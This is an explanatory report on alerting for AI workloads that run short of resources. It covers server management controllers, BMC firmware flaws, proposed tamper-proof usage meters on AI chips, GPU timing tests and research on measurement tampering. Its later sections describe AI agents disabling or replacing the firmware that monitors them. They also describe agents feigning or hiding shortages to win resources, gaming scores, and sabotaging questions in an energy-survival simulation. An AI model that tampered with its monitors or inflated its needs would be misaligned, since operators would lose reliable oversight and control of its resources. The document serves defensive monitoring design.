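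The alert can go to a person or to a program that responds automatically. The baseboard management controller (BMC) also accepts commands to shut down the server, restart it or cut its power, so a program can act even if the operating system has hung. However, a graceful shutdown works only if the operating system is still responding, and a forced one loses any work that the AI job has not saved.

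An invented example shows how much the choice of recipient matters. Suppose that the cooling in a server room fails, the air warms by 1°C a minute, and the servers have to stop at 50°C. An alert at 41°C leaves nine minutes. If a program detects it within one minute and the job needs five minutes to save its progress, three minutes remain. If the air warms by 2°C a minute, an alert at 41°C leaves only four and a half minutes, so the threshold would have to be 38°C:

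threshold = 50 − 2 × (1 + 5) = 38

If a person instead takes half an hour to read an email, the threshold would have to be 15°C even for the slower rise, and most server rooms are warmer than that. An email is therefore useful for getting the cooling repaired, but operators cannot rely on it to save the job.

### Testing the alert

The 41-degree event in Cisco's guide is a test message that can be sent without heating the sensor. If the message reaches the monitoring program, the route works, but the test would succeed even if the sensor were broken. The lamp check on the Tuninter aircraft had the same limitation.

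Each alert route also needs its own test. Cisco warns that a successful test of the Redfish event stream does not prove that SNMP messages or emails arrive.

A missing reading needs as much attention as an abnormal one. Cisco tells operators to treat a timeout, stale data or an unreachable BMC as "Unknown, not OK", and not to mistake a disabled sensor for a healthy one. This guards against a common error in which monitoring software keeps showing the last good value after the readings stop. The office robot's log had a similar fault, repeating a charge of 19% long after the first measurement.

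### Which shortages a BMC can detect

The BMC on Cisco's server covers the physical resources well. It measures much less of what an AI job needs from software:

| Resource | What the BMC can report | What it usually cannot report |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical supply | Presence, condition and output of each power supply | How long the building's backup power will last |
| Voltage | Readings outside the set limits | Spikes too brief for its sensors |
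| Cooling | Temperatures, fan speeds and missing fans | Whether the job can finish before the server overheats |
| Processor speed | Signs that a chip has slowed down to limit heat | How late the job will be |
| Memory | The amount installed and its health | How much is free |
| Tokens, context and queues | Nothing | How much is left, or how long a job will wait |

Power supplies give a particularly useful warning because they can fail one at a time. The Cisco server has 12 in an "N+M" arrangement, in which N supplies carry the load and M are spare. If the load needed nine, the first failure would leave two spares and the server would keep running at full power. An alert then could leave days for a repair. But if all 12 supplies draw on the same feed, one power cut stops them all at once, leaving no time to respond.

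Memory is harder to monitor. In Cisco's sample output, the BMC reports 3,072 GiB of installed memory and a health status of "OK". Both readings can stay the same when programs fill the memory, because filling it neither changes the amount installed nor counts as a hardware fault. The BMC would therefore miss the shortages that Zheng and colleagues recorded, in which a coding agent's memory use jumped by gigabytes within a second.

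Power consumption can roughly indicate what the job is doing. A processor that suddenly draws little power has probably stopped calculating, but the power reading is the same whether the job has finished, crashed, run out of tokens or started waiting for data.

Even with a correct physical warning, an operator may not know whether a job will finish in time. Suppose a job needs 20 hours at full speed and has to finish within 22. If heat slows the processors to 80% of full speed, the job takes 25 hours. The BMC can report the slowdown, but only the scheduling software has the deadline and the amount of work left, so a useful alert has to combine data from both.

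Monitoring software on the server itself can fill some of these gaps. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager checks the health of the processors from within the operating system. But according to Cisco, the tool's health checks have to be switched on again after every restart, so an operator who relies on them needs a startup script. The BMC does not depend on the operating system to start its checks.

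### Two routes from one sensor

A BMC usually sends alerts by an independent route, but its readings may come from the same source as the operating system's. *Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers*, by El-Haj-Mahmoud of the chip designer Arm and Lewis of the firmware company Insyde, describes a design that deliberately uses the same source for both. The paper is a vendors' account of their own system.

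In this design, sensors within the processor measure quantities such as temperature, voltage and activity. A small control processor on the same chip collects the readings. It sends them in-band to the operating system through shared memory, and out-of-band to a second control processor, which forwards them to the BMC. El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis describe the payloads on the two paths as identical.

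The BMC can still receive the readings if the operating system crashes. But if a sensor reads 20°C too low, or the control processor records its value incorrectly, the BMC and the operating system both receive the same wrong reading. An operator who compares the two copies may wrongly take their agreement as confirmation that the reading is correct.

Comparing the operating system's copy of a sensor reading with the BMC's can still expose software that alters its own copy. If the two copies come from the same sensor value but differ, something has gone wrong along one of the routes.

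The baseboard management controller (BMC) may not receive all of a server's readings, because the server's designers can choose to send some only to the operating system. The BMC uses basic readings, such as temperatures and fan targets, for its own alerts. It passes denser records to outside analysis software without examining them, so an alert based on those records also depends on that software.

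El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis demonstrated the system on simulated Arm processors, and Insyde then adapted it using its own commercial firmware, also in simulation. These demonstrations show that the software can work together, but not how accurate the sensors would be in a real server or how the routes would behave during a power fault.

### Measuring power outside the processor

On a GPU server, measuring the output of the power supplies is a simple way to check the processors' own readings. Because this measurement is separate, it can catch errors that comparing two copies of the same reading would miss.

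According to Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, a B300 processor is designed for up to 1,400 watts, so eight of them can draw 11,200 watts. Suppose the eight processors report 600 watts each, or 4,800 in total, while the server's power supplies deliver 13,000 watts. The rest of the server would have to be drawing the other 8,200 watts. If the rest normally draws about 2,000 watts, the processors' combined readings are probably about 6,200 watts too low.

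This check relies on different sensors, but both sets of readings pass through the BMC, so a faulty or compromised BMC could corrupt both. A metered power strip in the rack avoids that problem because it measures the electricity before it enters the server and can report over its own connection. But it cannot distinguish one processor from another, so it is better at confirming total power use than at finding the faulty part.

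Some supercomputers have used dedicated probes to measure power directly instead of relying on the processor's own estimate. HDEEM, developed for a cluster in Dresden, uses measuring circuits on each server board. D.A.V.I.D.E., an Italian supercomputer, used small separate computers to sample the power entering each node. The D.A.V.I.D.E. arrangement is more independent because its measuring computers are separate from the server boards.

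Fast probes matter more for AI than for steadier workloads. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki report that language models' highly synchronised bursts of calculation cause power spikes lasting microseconds, which can destabilise a chip's power supply. A program that reads a BMC once every 30 seconds will almost never catch one. Neither a human operator nor a program could respond within microseconds, so for a low-resource alert, fast probes are mainly useful for detecting when spikes become more frequent or larger.

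### What the BMC shares with the server

How independently the BMC can send alerts depends partly on how the owner connects it. Supermicro, which makes servers and motherboards, says its BMCs can use a dedicated network port or share one with the server. If they share a port, a broken cable or an overloaded connection can cut off both the server and the BMC's alerts. A dedicated port avoids this only if the network behind it is also separate.

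A BMC's power supply is harder to separate from the server's. Vertiv's *When BMC fails* argues that BMCs share the server's hardware and power supply, and often its network, so they can fail just when operators need them. Vertiv sells an alternative, a separate device that connects to each server's serial port, so it has an interest in making BMCs look unreliable. But its point about power is sound, because a BMC cannot send a warning if its server loses all power.

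Vertiv also claims that its serial consoles remain accessible whenever a BMC fails, and that customers can resolve up to 60% of incidents remotely in under 15 minutes. A console may well help an administrator recover a hung server. But it carries text from the server and does not measure power or temperature, and it receives nothing from a server that has lost electricity. Administrators can therefore use it to investigate an alert, but it does not replace the sensors.

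An outside program with its own power and network connection can raise an alarm when the BMC stops responding, but only after the power has gone out. An earlier warning would have to come from the building's electrical supply or backup batteries.

The server can also send commands to its BMC. Supermicro's feature list includes firmware updates from within the operating system, so administrators don't have to connect to each BMC separately. These updates also create a path from the monitored software to the firmware that monitors it. Before treating a BMC as independent, an operator would need to know which commands the server can send and whether any of them can change a threshold, disable a filter or clear the log.

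An AI agent with an administrator's password can undo the separation more simply, by changing the BMC's settings over the network as administrators legitimately do. In Cisco's examples, the password is on a separate management workstation. If an operator lets an agent run that workstation to manage a cluster, the agent can control the alerts for every server the password gives access to, including those it runs on.

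### The flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware

A security flaw can let someone take control of a BMC without a password. The most serious confirmed example is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware made by the American company AMI, which published an advisory in March 2025. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could bypass the BMC's authentication through its Redfish interface. The NVD lists MegaRAC SP-X 12 versions before 12.7 and 13 versions before 13.5 as affected. Versions 12.7 and 13.5 contain the fix.

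The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. According to Eclypsium, the security company that found it, an attacker could control the server remotely, install malware, alter firmware or permanently disable parts of the motherboard. The attacker could reach the flaw over the network or through the internal connection between the server and its BMC.

The internal connection between the server and its BMC matters most for an alert about AI, because a firewall that keeps outsiders off the management network does not necessarily block software already running on the server. Although the BMC had its own processor and network port, the alert on an affected machine was therefore less separate from the server than it seemed.

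MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that exploitation was "active" and the technical impact "total". On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave owners until 16 July to apply the manufacturer's remedy or, if there was none, stop using the product. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

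None of these accounts describes an attacker falsifying a low-resource alert. But an intruder who can alter the firmware controls the program that reads the sensors, writes the log and sends the warnings. They could suppress a real alert, send a false one or switch off the server.

One supplier's firmware can also appear in products from several companies. NVD lists nine NetApp products as affected by the AMI flaw. The flaw could therefore be a common cause of failure across a whole data centre. Comparing a server's readings with those of its neighbours offers little protection if all their BMCs run the same vulnerable firmware.

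Some of the Redfish commands in Cisco's guide to the B300 server include AMI's name, which suggests that the server's BMC also uses AMI software. This does not show that the server was ever vulnerable. The guide describes firmware from 2026, and the server's owner would have to check Cisco's advisories to find out whether it was.

An older flaw in AMI's firmware more directly involved commands from a server to its BMC. According to Intruder, a security company that republishes vulnerability records, the BMC's IPMI software let the server write to a protected memory chip without authentication. This could bypass secure boot, which checks that only approved software runs when the server starts.

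### Advisories in 2026

Manufacturers continued to find and fix serious flaws in 2026. In April, Cisco disclosed that an error in how its Integrated Management Controller handled password changes could let an attacker without a password gain administrator access. It was the most serious of ten flaws Cisco fixed. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre urged owners to install the update with the highest priority, although CISA's catalogue did not list the flaw as exploited at that point. Cisco's guide to the B300 server calls that server's controller simply a BMC, so the model may not have been affected.

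Other flaws required an attacker to have some access already. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) describes one that let an authorised user run arbitrary code on a Supermicro BMC or stop it from working. Stopping the BMC is enough to block an alert, unless the recipient treats silence as a warning. Dell's *DSA-2026-113* (2026) covers several flaws in its iDRAC controllers, and Dell rates their overall impact as medium.

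Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava found more than 36,000 BMCs exposed to the internet with an IPMI flaw known for 13 years. Many owners had therefore neither fixed the flaw nor put their BMCs on a private network.

The advisories do not show that BMCs are getting less secure, since more researchers looking for flaws may find more of them. AMI's monthly advisory for September, *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026), lists a flaw in AMI's startup firmware but none in MegaRAC. Operators still need to update BMCs regularly, as they would any other computer.

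Cisco warns that a firmware upgrade can make the BMC temporarily unreachable, which interrupts monitoring. An outside power meter can provide some of the missing monitoring during the upgrade, and operators can avoid updating all the servers in a cluster at once.

### Signed firmware and a hardware root of trust

Supermicro lists two defences against altered firmware. Its BMC firmware is digitally signed, so the controller can check that the manufacturer issued it. Newer models also have a hardware root of trust, a protected component where firmware checks begin before the firmware runs. Other listed features include a lockdown mode and limits on which network addresses can connect.

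These are the manufacturer's descriptions of its own products, and a signature check can fail. In January 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* described two flaws that could let an attacker with high-level access install specially crafted firmware despite the check. The security company Binarly found one of them, which its *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* attributes to an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw. Binarly warns that an attacker could take full control of the BMC, keep that control after the BMC restarts and gain access to the server's operating system.

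Even a perfect signature check cannot show that firmware is free of flaws or that its readings are correct. AMI itself issued the firmware that contained the AMI flaw, so a valid signature would not have protected a server that ran it. Genuine firmware can also report a wrong value from a broken sensor.

Signed firmware is still worth having because it makes lasting control of a BMC much harder for someone who cannot defeat the signature check. It works best combined with limits on who can reach the BMC. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085* advises owners to put the management port on a separate network that is unreachable from the internet.

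If a server runs an AI agent with administrator rights, its owner also needs to restrict the internal connection. The owner could disable it, where the BMC allows this, or limit it to reading the sensors. Administrators would then have to install BMC updates over the management network instead of from the server's operating system. This is less convenient, but it keeps the agent from using an ordinary update tool to replace the firmware that monitors its server.

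## Proposed usage meters on AI chips

A server's owner can stop its software from replacing the firmware that monitors it, but it is harder for a government to measure how much computing the owner does, because the owner controls the software, the firmware and the building. To address this, researchers in AI governance have proposed secure meters, which are usage counters inside AI chips that the chip's user cannot reset or alter. The researchers want the meters to detect excessive computing, but engineers could adapt one version, which counts down an allowance, to warn that a chip's allowance is about to run out.

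### Why governments would want to count operations

Developers usually need more arithmetic to train a more capable model, so some laws use the number of operations as a rough guide to risk. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves.

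An agreement between rival states would need stronger evidence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a treaty that bans training runs above a set size and moves large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. If states did not trust the monitoring, their last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would stop people from using existing models, which the treaty is supposed to allow. A trustworthy meter could let that use continue.

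### What a secure meter would count

AI chips already contain performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their code runs slowly. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that these counters are unsuitable for checking on the user because the user can control and reset them. A developer could exceed a limit and then clear the count.

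A secure meter would count much the same things, including arithmetic operations, instructions, data moved to and from memory, and data sent off the chip. It would also count the use of tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices and do most of a language model's arithmetic. It could reset to zero only with authorisation, such as when a licence is renewed.

The chip also has to keep the count when it loses power. Flash memory keeps its contents without electricity, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip could not save the count there after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could erase almost an hour of use from the count by cutting the power just before each save.

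The chip would sign each count it reports with a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm which chip sent the report and that nobody had changed it on the way. A valid signature does not show that the count is correct.

An alert about falling use would also need a reliable clock, because the rate of use is the difference between two running totals divided by the time between them. If someone made the clock run at half speed, a chip doing half its usual work would appear to be working normally. O'Gara and colleagues propose a protected clock, mainly so that licences expire on time.

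The protective hardware also needs a low-battery alert. Its tamper sensors have to work while the chip is in storage or in transit, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside the sealed enclosure. Capacitors could detect that the battery is nearly empty and trigger a response. This alert would not depend on the AI software or on a person, but the response might resemble the one for tampering, which can include deleting keys or disabling the chip. An owner would want an earlier warning, with enough time to restore power.

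### Three designs and their readiness

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 processor. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single protective barrier surrounds them.

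The second design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Engineers can protect one processor more easily than thousands of blocks, but its failure would disable the whole system, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip. The third design adapts the existing performance counters and is the cheapest. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined attacker because firmware can reach the counters.

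In April 2026, Ansari described on-chip metering as plausible but lacking working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists efficient design and integration into existing computing infrastructure as work still to do. Barnett says that chip monitoring in general has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states.

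These delays matter because manufacturers keep selling chips without meters. A method that works on existing chips could start sooner, but it would probably have to rely on the counters and firmware that Ansari considers weakest.

### Privacy, cost and false alarms

Companies may fear that a meter would leak trade secrets, and governments may not want anyone to learn what their military chips are doing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could speed up a race between developers, as rivals copy a breakthrough or hurry to stay ahead. They also cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a built-in way for US agencies to listen to phone calls. It was never widely used because people objected to its surveillance and weak security.

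The proposals include several safeguards. Regulators could limit meters to data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. The meters could report only the few numbers a rule requires, with the owner's knowledge, and designers could publish how the meters work. Chips could also enforce a limit themselves without sending any data to a regulator.

Frequent counts of operations from a whole data centre could show when a company began a large training run, though a count reveals less than a recorded phone call. Enforcing the limit on the chip avoids that leak, but it gives whoever issues the licences the power to stop a company's work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that changes could require approval from several countries, which would make misuse harder but could delay a legitimate renewal.

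Sealed enclosures have to let out the heat from chips that draw hundreds of watts, and they can prevent technicians from making repairs. They can also raise false alarms, any of which could disable a chip or interrupt training. If each chip's enclosure wrongly detected tampering once every ten years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false alarms a day.

### Turning a limit into a low-resource alert

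Under what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip has a signed computing budget like the one proposed in *Resourced Authority*. Once the meter shows the chip has used its allowance, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another licence. According to Ansari, one version from the research organisation RAND would cut an H100-type processor to 1% of its performance.

Such a meter tracks the remaining allowance as well as past use, so it could trigger a warning before the chip slows down. Suppose a licence covers 30 days of work at full speed and a renewal takes up to three days. An alert when 10% of the allowance remains leaves at least three days, because the chip cannot exceed full speed. At half speed, it leaves six days. Like other meters, this one does not show whether the allowance will be enough for a particular job.

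A meter that warns the owner is also easier to secure than one used to check on the owner. It only has to withstand the software on the chip, not someone who can open the machine with laboratory tools, so it may not need an enclosure that destroys the chip when opened. An adapted performance counter could be enough if the manufacturer stopped that software from changing it. The readings would also not have to leave the company, which answers most of the privacy objections.

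A counter that can only go up prevents an operator from lowering the count to stay below a legal limit. It would not prevent a system from hiding a shortage of computing by running pointless calculations to keep the count normal, so the meter would also need protection against inflated readings.

The owner also has to keep the licences in a cluster from all running out at once, which would happen if they started on the same day and the chips worked at the same rate. One late delivery could then stop every chip. Staggered renewals would reduce that risk, but if a job needs all the chips at once, even a few expired licences could delay it.

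### Tests that do not rely on the chip's counters

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the use of AI processors (GPUs) without trusting any hardware. They point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the protected processor areas that could hold a secure meter. They instead give the GPU a problem and time its answer.

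In each test, an outside computer sends the GPU a problem based on fresh random numbers, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. It then checks whether the answer is correct and how long it took. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer. The tests therefore roughly indicate spare capacity, which is closer to what a low-resource alert needs than a count of completed operations.

The first test uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The GPU has to find, by trial and error, an input whose result falls below a target. The outside computer can check that input with a single calculation. On Nvidia's T4 processor, the researchers collected 300 solutions with no other work running, then with a small language model running and then with a larger one. The small model slowed the search moderately and the larger one slowed it more.

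Because finding a solution involves luck, the test needs many attempts. The solution times follow an exponential distribution, in which about one solution in 20 takes more than three times the average even if nothing is wrong. The random error in an average of *n* solutions is roughly:

error = average time ÷ √*n*

An average of 100 solutions therefore has an error of about 10%. If each solution takes a second, the monitor needs 100 seconds to detect a moderate slowdown.

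The second test depends much less on luck. The GPU squares a large number repeatedly, and each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors cannot make a chain of steps finish sooner. The T4 ran 256 of these chains in parallel. Their times varied much less than those of the hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Language models slowed this test too, by an amount that depended on which parts of the GPU they used.

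The third test used an H100 and puzzles that require multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. The puzzles use the tensor cores, so they compete directly with a language model for them. Larger models again caused longer delays.

The fourth test checks memory instead of speed:

1. The outside computer fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data that the GPU cannot compress.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends a question that the GPU can answer only by reading scattered parts of those data.
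3. It measures the delay. If the data have moved to the server's main memory, the GPU has to fetch them over a slower connection.

On an H100, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in main memory, which was enough to tell the two cases apart easily. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model that was too large for the GPU's memory pushed some of the test data out and made the answers visibly slower.

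### What the tests cost and what they miss

Monfared and colleagues compared the tests' overhead over ten-minute runs. The three puzzle tests ran continuously, used noticeably more power and slowed the language model. The memory test had little effect on power or speed, but it occupied its 60 GB of memory for the whole run. An H100 usually has 80 GB, so a memory alert built this way would itself cause many of the shortages it detected.

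The tests also have no agreed alarm level. Monfared and colleagues show that the timings differ, but they do not calculate how often a threshold would miss a busy GPU or wrongly flag an idle one. They suggest that future systems might detect "starvation", in which a job gets too little computing, but they do not test this. A slow answer can also come from an overheated GPU or a congested network. The method subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay, which does not correct for sudden changes in that delay.

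A dishonest operator could pass the problem to another GPU of the same model, because the fingerprint the researchers add, based on tiny rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic, identifies only the model, not the individual chip. They accept this because they mainly want to rule out other types of hardware. In a low-resource alert, however, it would be a serious flaw, because an overloaded machine could appear to have spare capacity by sending its test to an idle one.

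The operator could also keep the 60 GB of test data in place and run a large model in the remaining memory. The researchers expect this to discourage cheating because the model would run much slower. The delay may deter a company that wants fast results, but a patient operator could accept it.

### When a chip's operations fall by half

Suppose a secure meter shows that a chip performed 400 trillion operations a second yesterday and 200 trillion today. The count is correct, the clock is accurate and the signature is valid. The owner still cannot tell from the meter whether anything has run short:

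| Possible explanation | What is short | What else the owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip slowed down to limit heat | Cooling | Temperature and clock speed |
| The chip is waiting for data | Memory or network capacity | Data traffic and waiting time |
| Another user has half of the chip's time | Processor time | The scheduler's allocations |
| The agent spent its budget at midday | Money or tokens | The provider's billing system |
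| Customers sent fewer requests | Nothing | The number of requests |
| The job finished at midday | Nothing | The scheduler's list of jobs |
| New software does the same work with fewer operations | Nothing | The amount of work completed |

More meters would narrow down the possible causes of a drop in operations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest tracking several quantities, partly so that one meter can expose tampering with another. If clock cycles and operations both fell by half, the chip may have slowed down because of heat. If only operations fell, the chip probably spent more time waiting. But many chips also slow their clocks when they have nothing to do, so the two counts cannot distinguish overheating from a lack of work. For that, the owner needs a temperature reading, such as the one from the server's management controller.

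The most useful extra measurement is the amount of work waiting, because low use suggests a shortage only if there are jobs the chip could be doing. An alert could therefore require both a fall in operations and a growing queue. But the queue, unlike the meter, is usually kept in software, so an agent with access to it could add or remove jobs.

The queue can also show a shortage that the meter doesn't detect. If a chip is already at full speed when requests double, it still performs 400 trillion operations a second, so the meter's reading stays the same while customers wait longer and longer.

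A correct alert may not mean the agent should get more computing time. If the operator deliberately gave half of the chip's time to another user, the agent has less time than before, but nothing is broken. Automatically restoring the agent's share would overrule the operator's decision. The alert should go to someone who knows about the limit, or to a program that can check for it before giving the agent more time.

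## When the monitored system can change what the alert reads

An agent that can add or remove jobs in a queue can trigger a false alert or prevent a true one without touching the chip's meter. In AI research, measurement tampering means making the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. Tampering with a low-resource alert can also mean making the measurements look bad. The rate of tampering, unlike the rate of accidental faults, depends on what the system gains from it and can change whenever someone retrains the system or changes its rules.

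### An early benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a detector can recognise tampering when every measurement looks good. Its simplest examples are short Python programs that start with a list called a vault, which contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the vault. Three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

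A program is a real positive if all three checks are positive and the diamond is still there. It is a fake positive if all three are positive but the diamond is gone, for example because the vault now holds a decoy and other code has changed the checks. The researchers wrote 29 easy templates, which could not produce fake positives, and 76 harder ones. They generated 5,000 trusted programs from the easy templates and 20,000 untrusted programs from both kinds. Among the untrusted programs with three positive checks, one in five was a fake positive, but the detectors had no labels identifying which ones.

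The other three datasets use the same structure. One contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target, in which an auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and reviews the transactions. In another, a function passes all its tests but may still be wrong. In the last and most artificial, the task is to judge whether a text meets a condition from three features of a rewritten version.

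The most successful detector learned from tampering that had only partly worked:

1. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text of each program.
2. They collected untrusted programs whose measurements disagreed, which suggested that something had interfered with them.
3. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish these from trusted programs by using the language model's internal activity.
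4. They applied the probe to programs whose measurements were all positive.

On the diamond programs, the probe ranked a real positive above a fake one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which looked for anything unlike the trusted examples, scored 91%. A method that retrained the language model without some of the untrusted measurements scored 89%. With a cutoff meant to let 5% of the fakes through, the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

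The paper's results section says no method came close to a classifier trained on the correct answers, but its summary table says four did. On the stories, the best probe clearly fell short of such a classifier. On the computer functions, no method beat the simplest baselines. Disagreement between tests is poor evidence of tampering, because a wrong function can pass some tests and fail others without any tampering.

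In one variation of the stories, the text said outright whether the auditor would find signs of interference, and the best probe stopped working. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to predict whether an overseer would notice tampering, instead of whether tampering had occurred. Such a detector would miss tampering that people were also likely to miss.

The benchmark is three years old, and its detectors used models with at most 7 billion parameters. The researchers themselves wrote the tampering into the examples and did not train any AI system to evade the detectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later tested a wider range of detectors designed to detect unusual activity inside a model. They found that some worked very well on certain tasks but none worked across all models and tasks, and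 concluded that the approach may suit low-stakes uses but probably needs to improve before high-stakes ones.

Some newer research examines agents that can do the tampering themselves. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is a benchmark that gives agents machine-learning tasks judged by a single score. It records whether an agent changes how the score is calculated or reported, or gains access to test data it should not have.

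### Four points of influence

A monitored system can influence a low-resource alert at four points:

| Point of influence | What the system can change | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Its own account of what it has or needs | A coding agent's estimate of the tokens it needs | A meter outside the system |
| Sensor or threshold | The reading, or the level that triggers the alert | A chip counter that the user can reset | Settings and counters that the system cannot write to |
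| Route | Whether the alert arrives | A server's management controller with a security flaw | A separate route, and an alarm if messages stop |
| Measured quantity | How much of the resource is really left | An agent that spends its budget faster | A comparison with the work completed |

Misleading reports from the system are the easiest problem to avoid, because the alert can ignore them. Agents also make honest mistakes about their budgets, which is already a good reason to ignore their reports. Protecting the sensor, threshold and route is mostly ordinary computer security, which limits what the system has permission to change.

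The measured quantity is harder to protect because the system has to use resources to do its job. Suppose an agent has a million tokens for a task, and an alert sounds when 200,000 remain. If the agent uses 10,000 tokens a minute, the alert sounds after 80 minutes. If it uses 40,000 a minute, the alert sounds after 20. In both cases the count is correct, nobody has moved the threshold, and the message arrives. The shortage is real, so even a perfect sensor cannot prevent the earlier alert.

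The meter gives the same reading whether the agent spent the tokens on a legitimate need such as a difficult bug, got stuck in a loop, or learned that shortages bring extra tokens.

Roger and colleagues give a similar example in which an AI system operates a power plant. The system could make the plant appear productive by hacking the electricity meters, which would be tampering with a sensor. It could also buy electricity elsewhere and resell it, in which case the sales records could be accurate even if the plant had generated nothing.

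### Hidden and feigned shortages

Whether a system benefits from hiding a shortage or showing one depends on what happens after the alert. If the alert stops the system, an agent trained to complete tasks may score better when the alert stays silent. The same agent may score better when the alert sounds if that brings more computing time. Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the agent's score, so the agent can learn to influence the alert without any wish to deceive.

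The 2023 benchmark scored detectors only on outcomes that looked good. Roger and colleagues considered mistaking a good outcome for a bad one less serious in training than the reverse. If a developer rejects good code because it looks bad, the AI system learns to write code that is good and also looks good. This reasoning does not apply to an alert that grants resources, because a system can gain by looking worse off than it is.

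A hidden shortage does its damage when the resource runs out. Feigned shortages do damage earlier, by making it harder to recognise the real ones. In an invented example, a system runs for 10,000 hours and is short of a resource in 5% of them, or 500 hours. The alert detects 95% of these shortages and sounds falsely in 2% of the other 9,500 hours. It therefore gives 475 true alerts and 190 false ones:

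475 ÷ (475 + 190) = 71% real

Now suppose that the system also triggers an alert in 10% of the other hours, or 950. The alert still sounds falsely in 2% of the remaining 8,550 hours, which adds 171:

475 ÷ (475 + 950 + 171) = 30% real

The alert still detects as many real shortages as before, but seven out of ten alerts are now false because of feigned shortages. People who answer the alerts may start to ignore them, as the Air France crew ignored their low-fuel alert, and so miss real shortages.

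If the system instead creates real shortages in those 950 hours by spending faster, the alert detects about 900 of them, and these alerts are correct. The share of alerts that match a real shortage rises to 89%, so the alert appears more accurate than before the system interfered. Yet only 31% of the alerts concern shortages that would have happened anyway. An operator who checks only whether each alert matches the meter would not notice the problem.

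### Agents that need energy to keep running

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, simulated a group of agents that shut down when they run out of energy. Five agents, using small language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions and spent it on every token they generated:

energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

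At this rate, a 4-billion-parameter model used 300 units of energy per 10,000 tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model used 450. An agent gained 200, 500 or 800 units for a correct answer, depending on the question's difficulty. In each of 30 rounds, the agents recommended actions to one another, then each chose to answer a question, donate energy or do nothing. An agent with no energy could restart only if another agent donated some.

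In the competitive version, each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy. No agent donated in the baseline runs, and both larger models ran out of energy in all five. In the cooperative version, the agents were prompted to maximise the group's total. The larger models received 59 donations over five runs and stayed active longer, although they still ran out every time. One of the small models donated on 29% of its turns. It ran out in two of the five cooperative runs but in none of the competitive ones.

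Most of the donations therefore went to the agents that earned the least for each unit they used. In the cooperative version, the two larger models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units per unit used. A real shortage caused by heavy use can attract more resources, even if nobody planned it. The larger models do not appear to have wasted energy to attract donations, since they used less per round in the cooperative version than in the competitive one. However, they may have used less because an agent that has just restarted may have less energy available.

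When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated any. This suggests that the agents mainly used donations to restart one another, not to even out their energy levels.

The simulation did not test false claims of shortage. The agents could see one another's energy levels, so a false claim about the current level would have been easy to check. Hansen and colleagues counted requests for donations, which occurred in both versions, but did not measure whether agents exaggerated their need. They considered requests in the competitive version selfish, because each agent was working only for its own total.

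In another experiment, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times, all in the competitive version. This is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that sabotaged a question also gave up its chance to earn energy that turn. The prompt also made staying active a main goal, so the simulation cannot show whether agents would seek energy without that instruction.

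### How cheating changed a measurement

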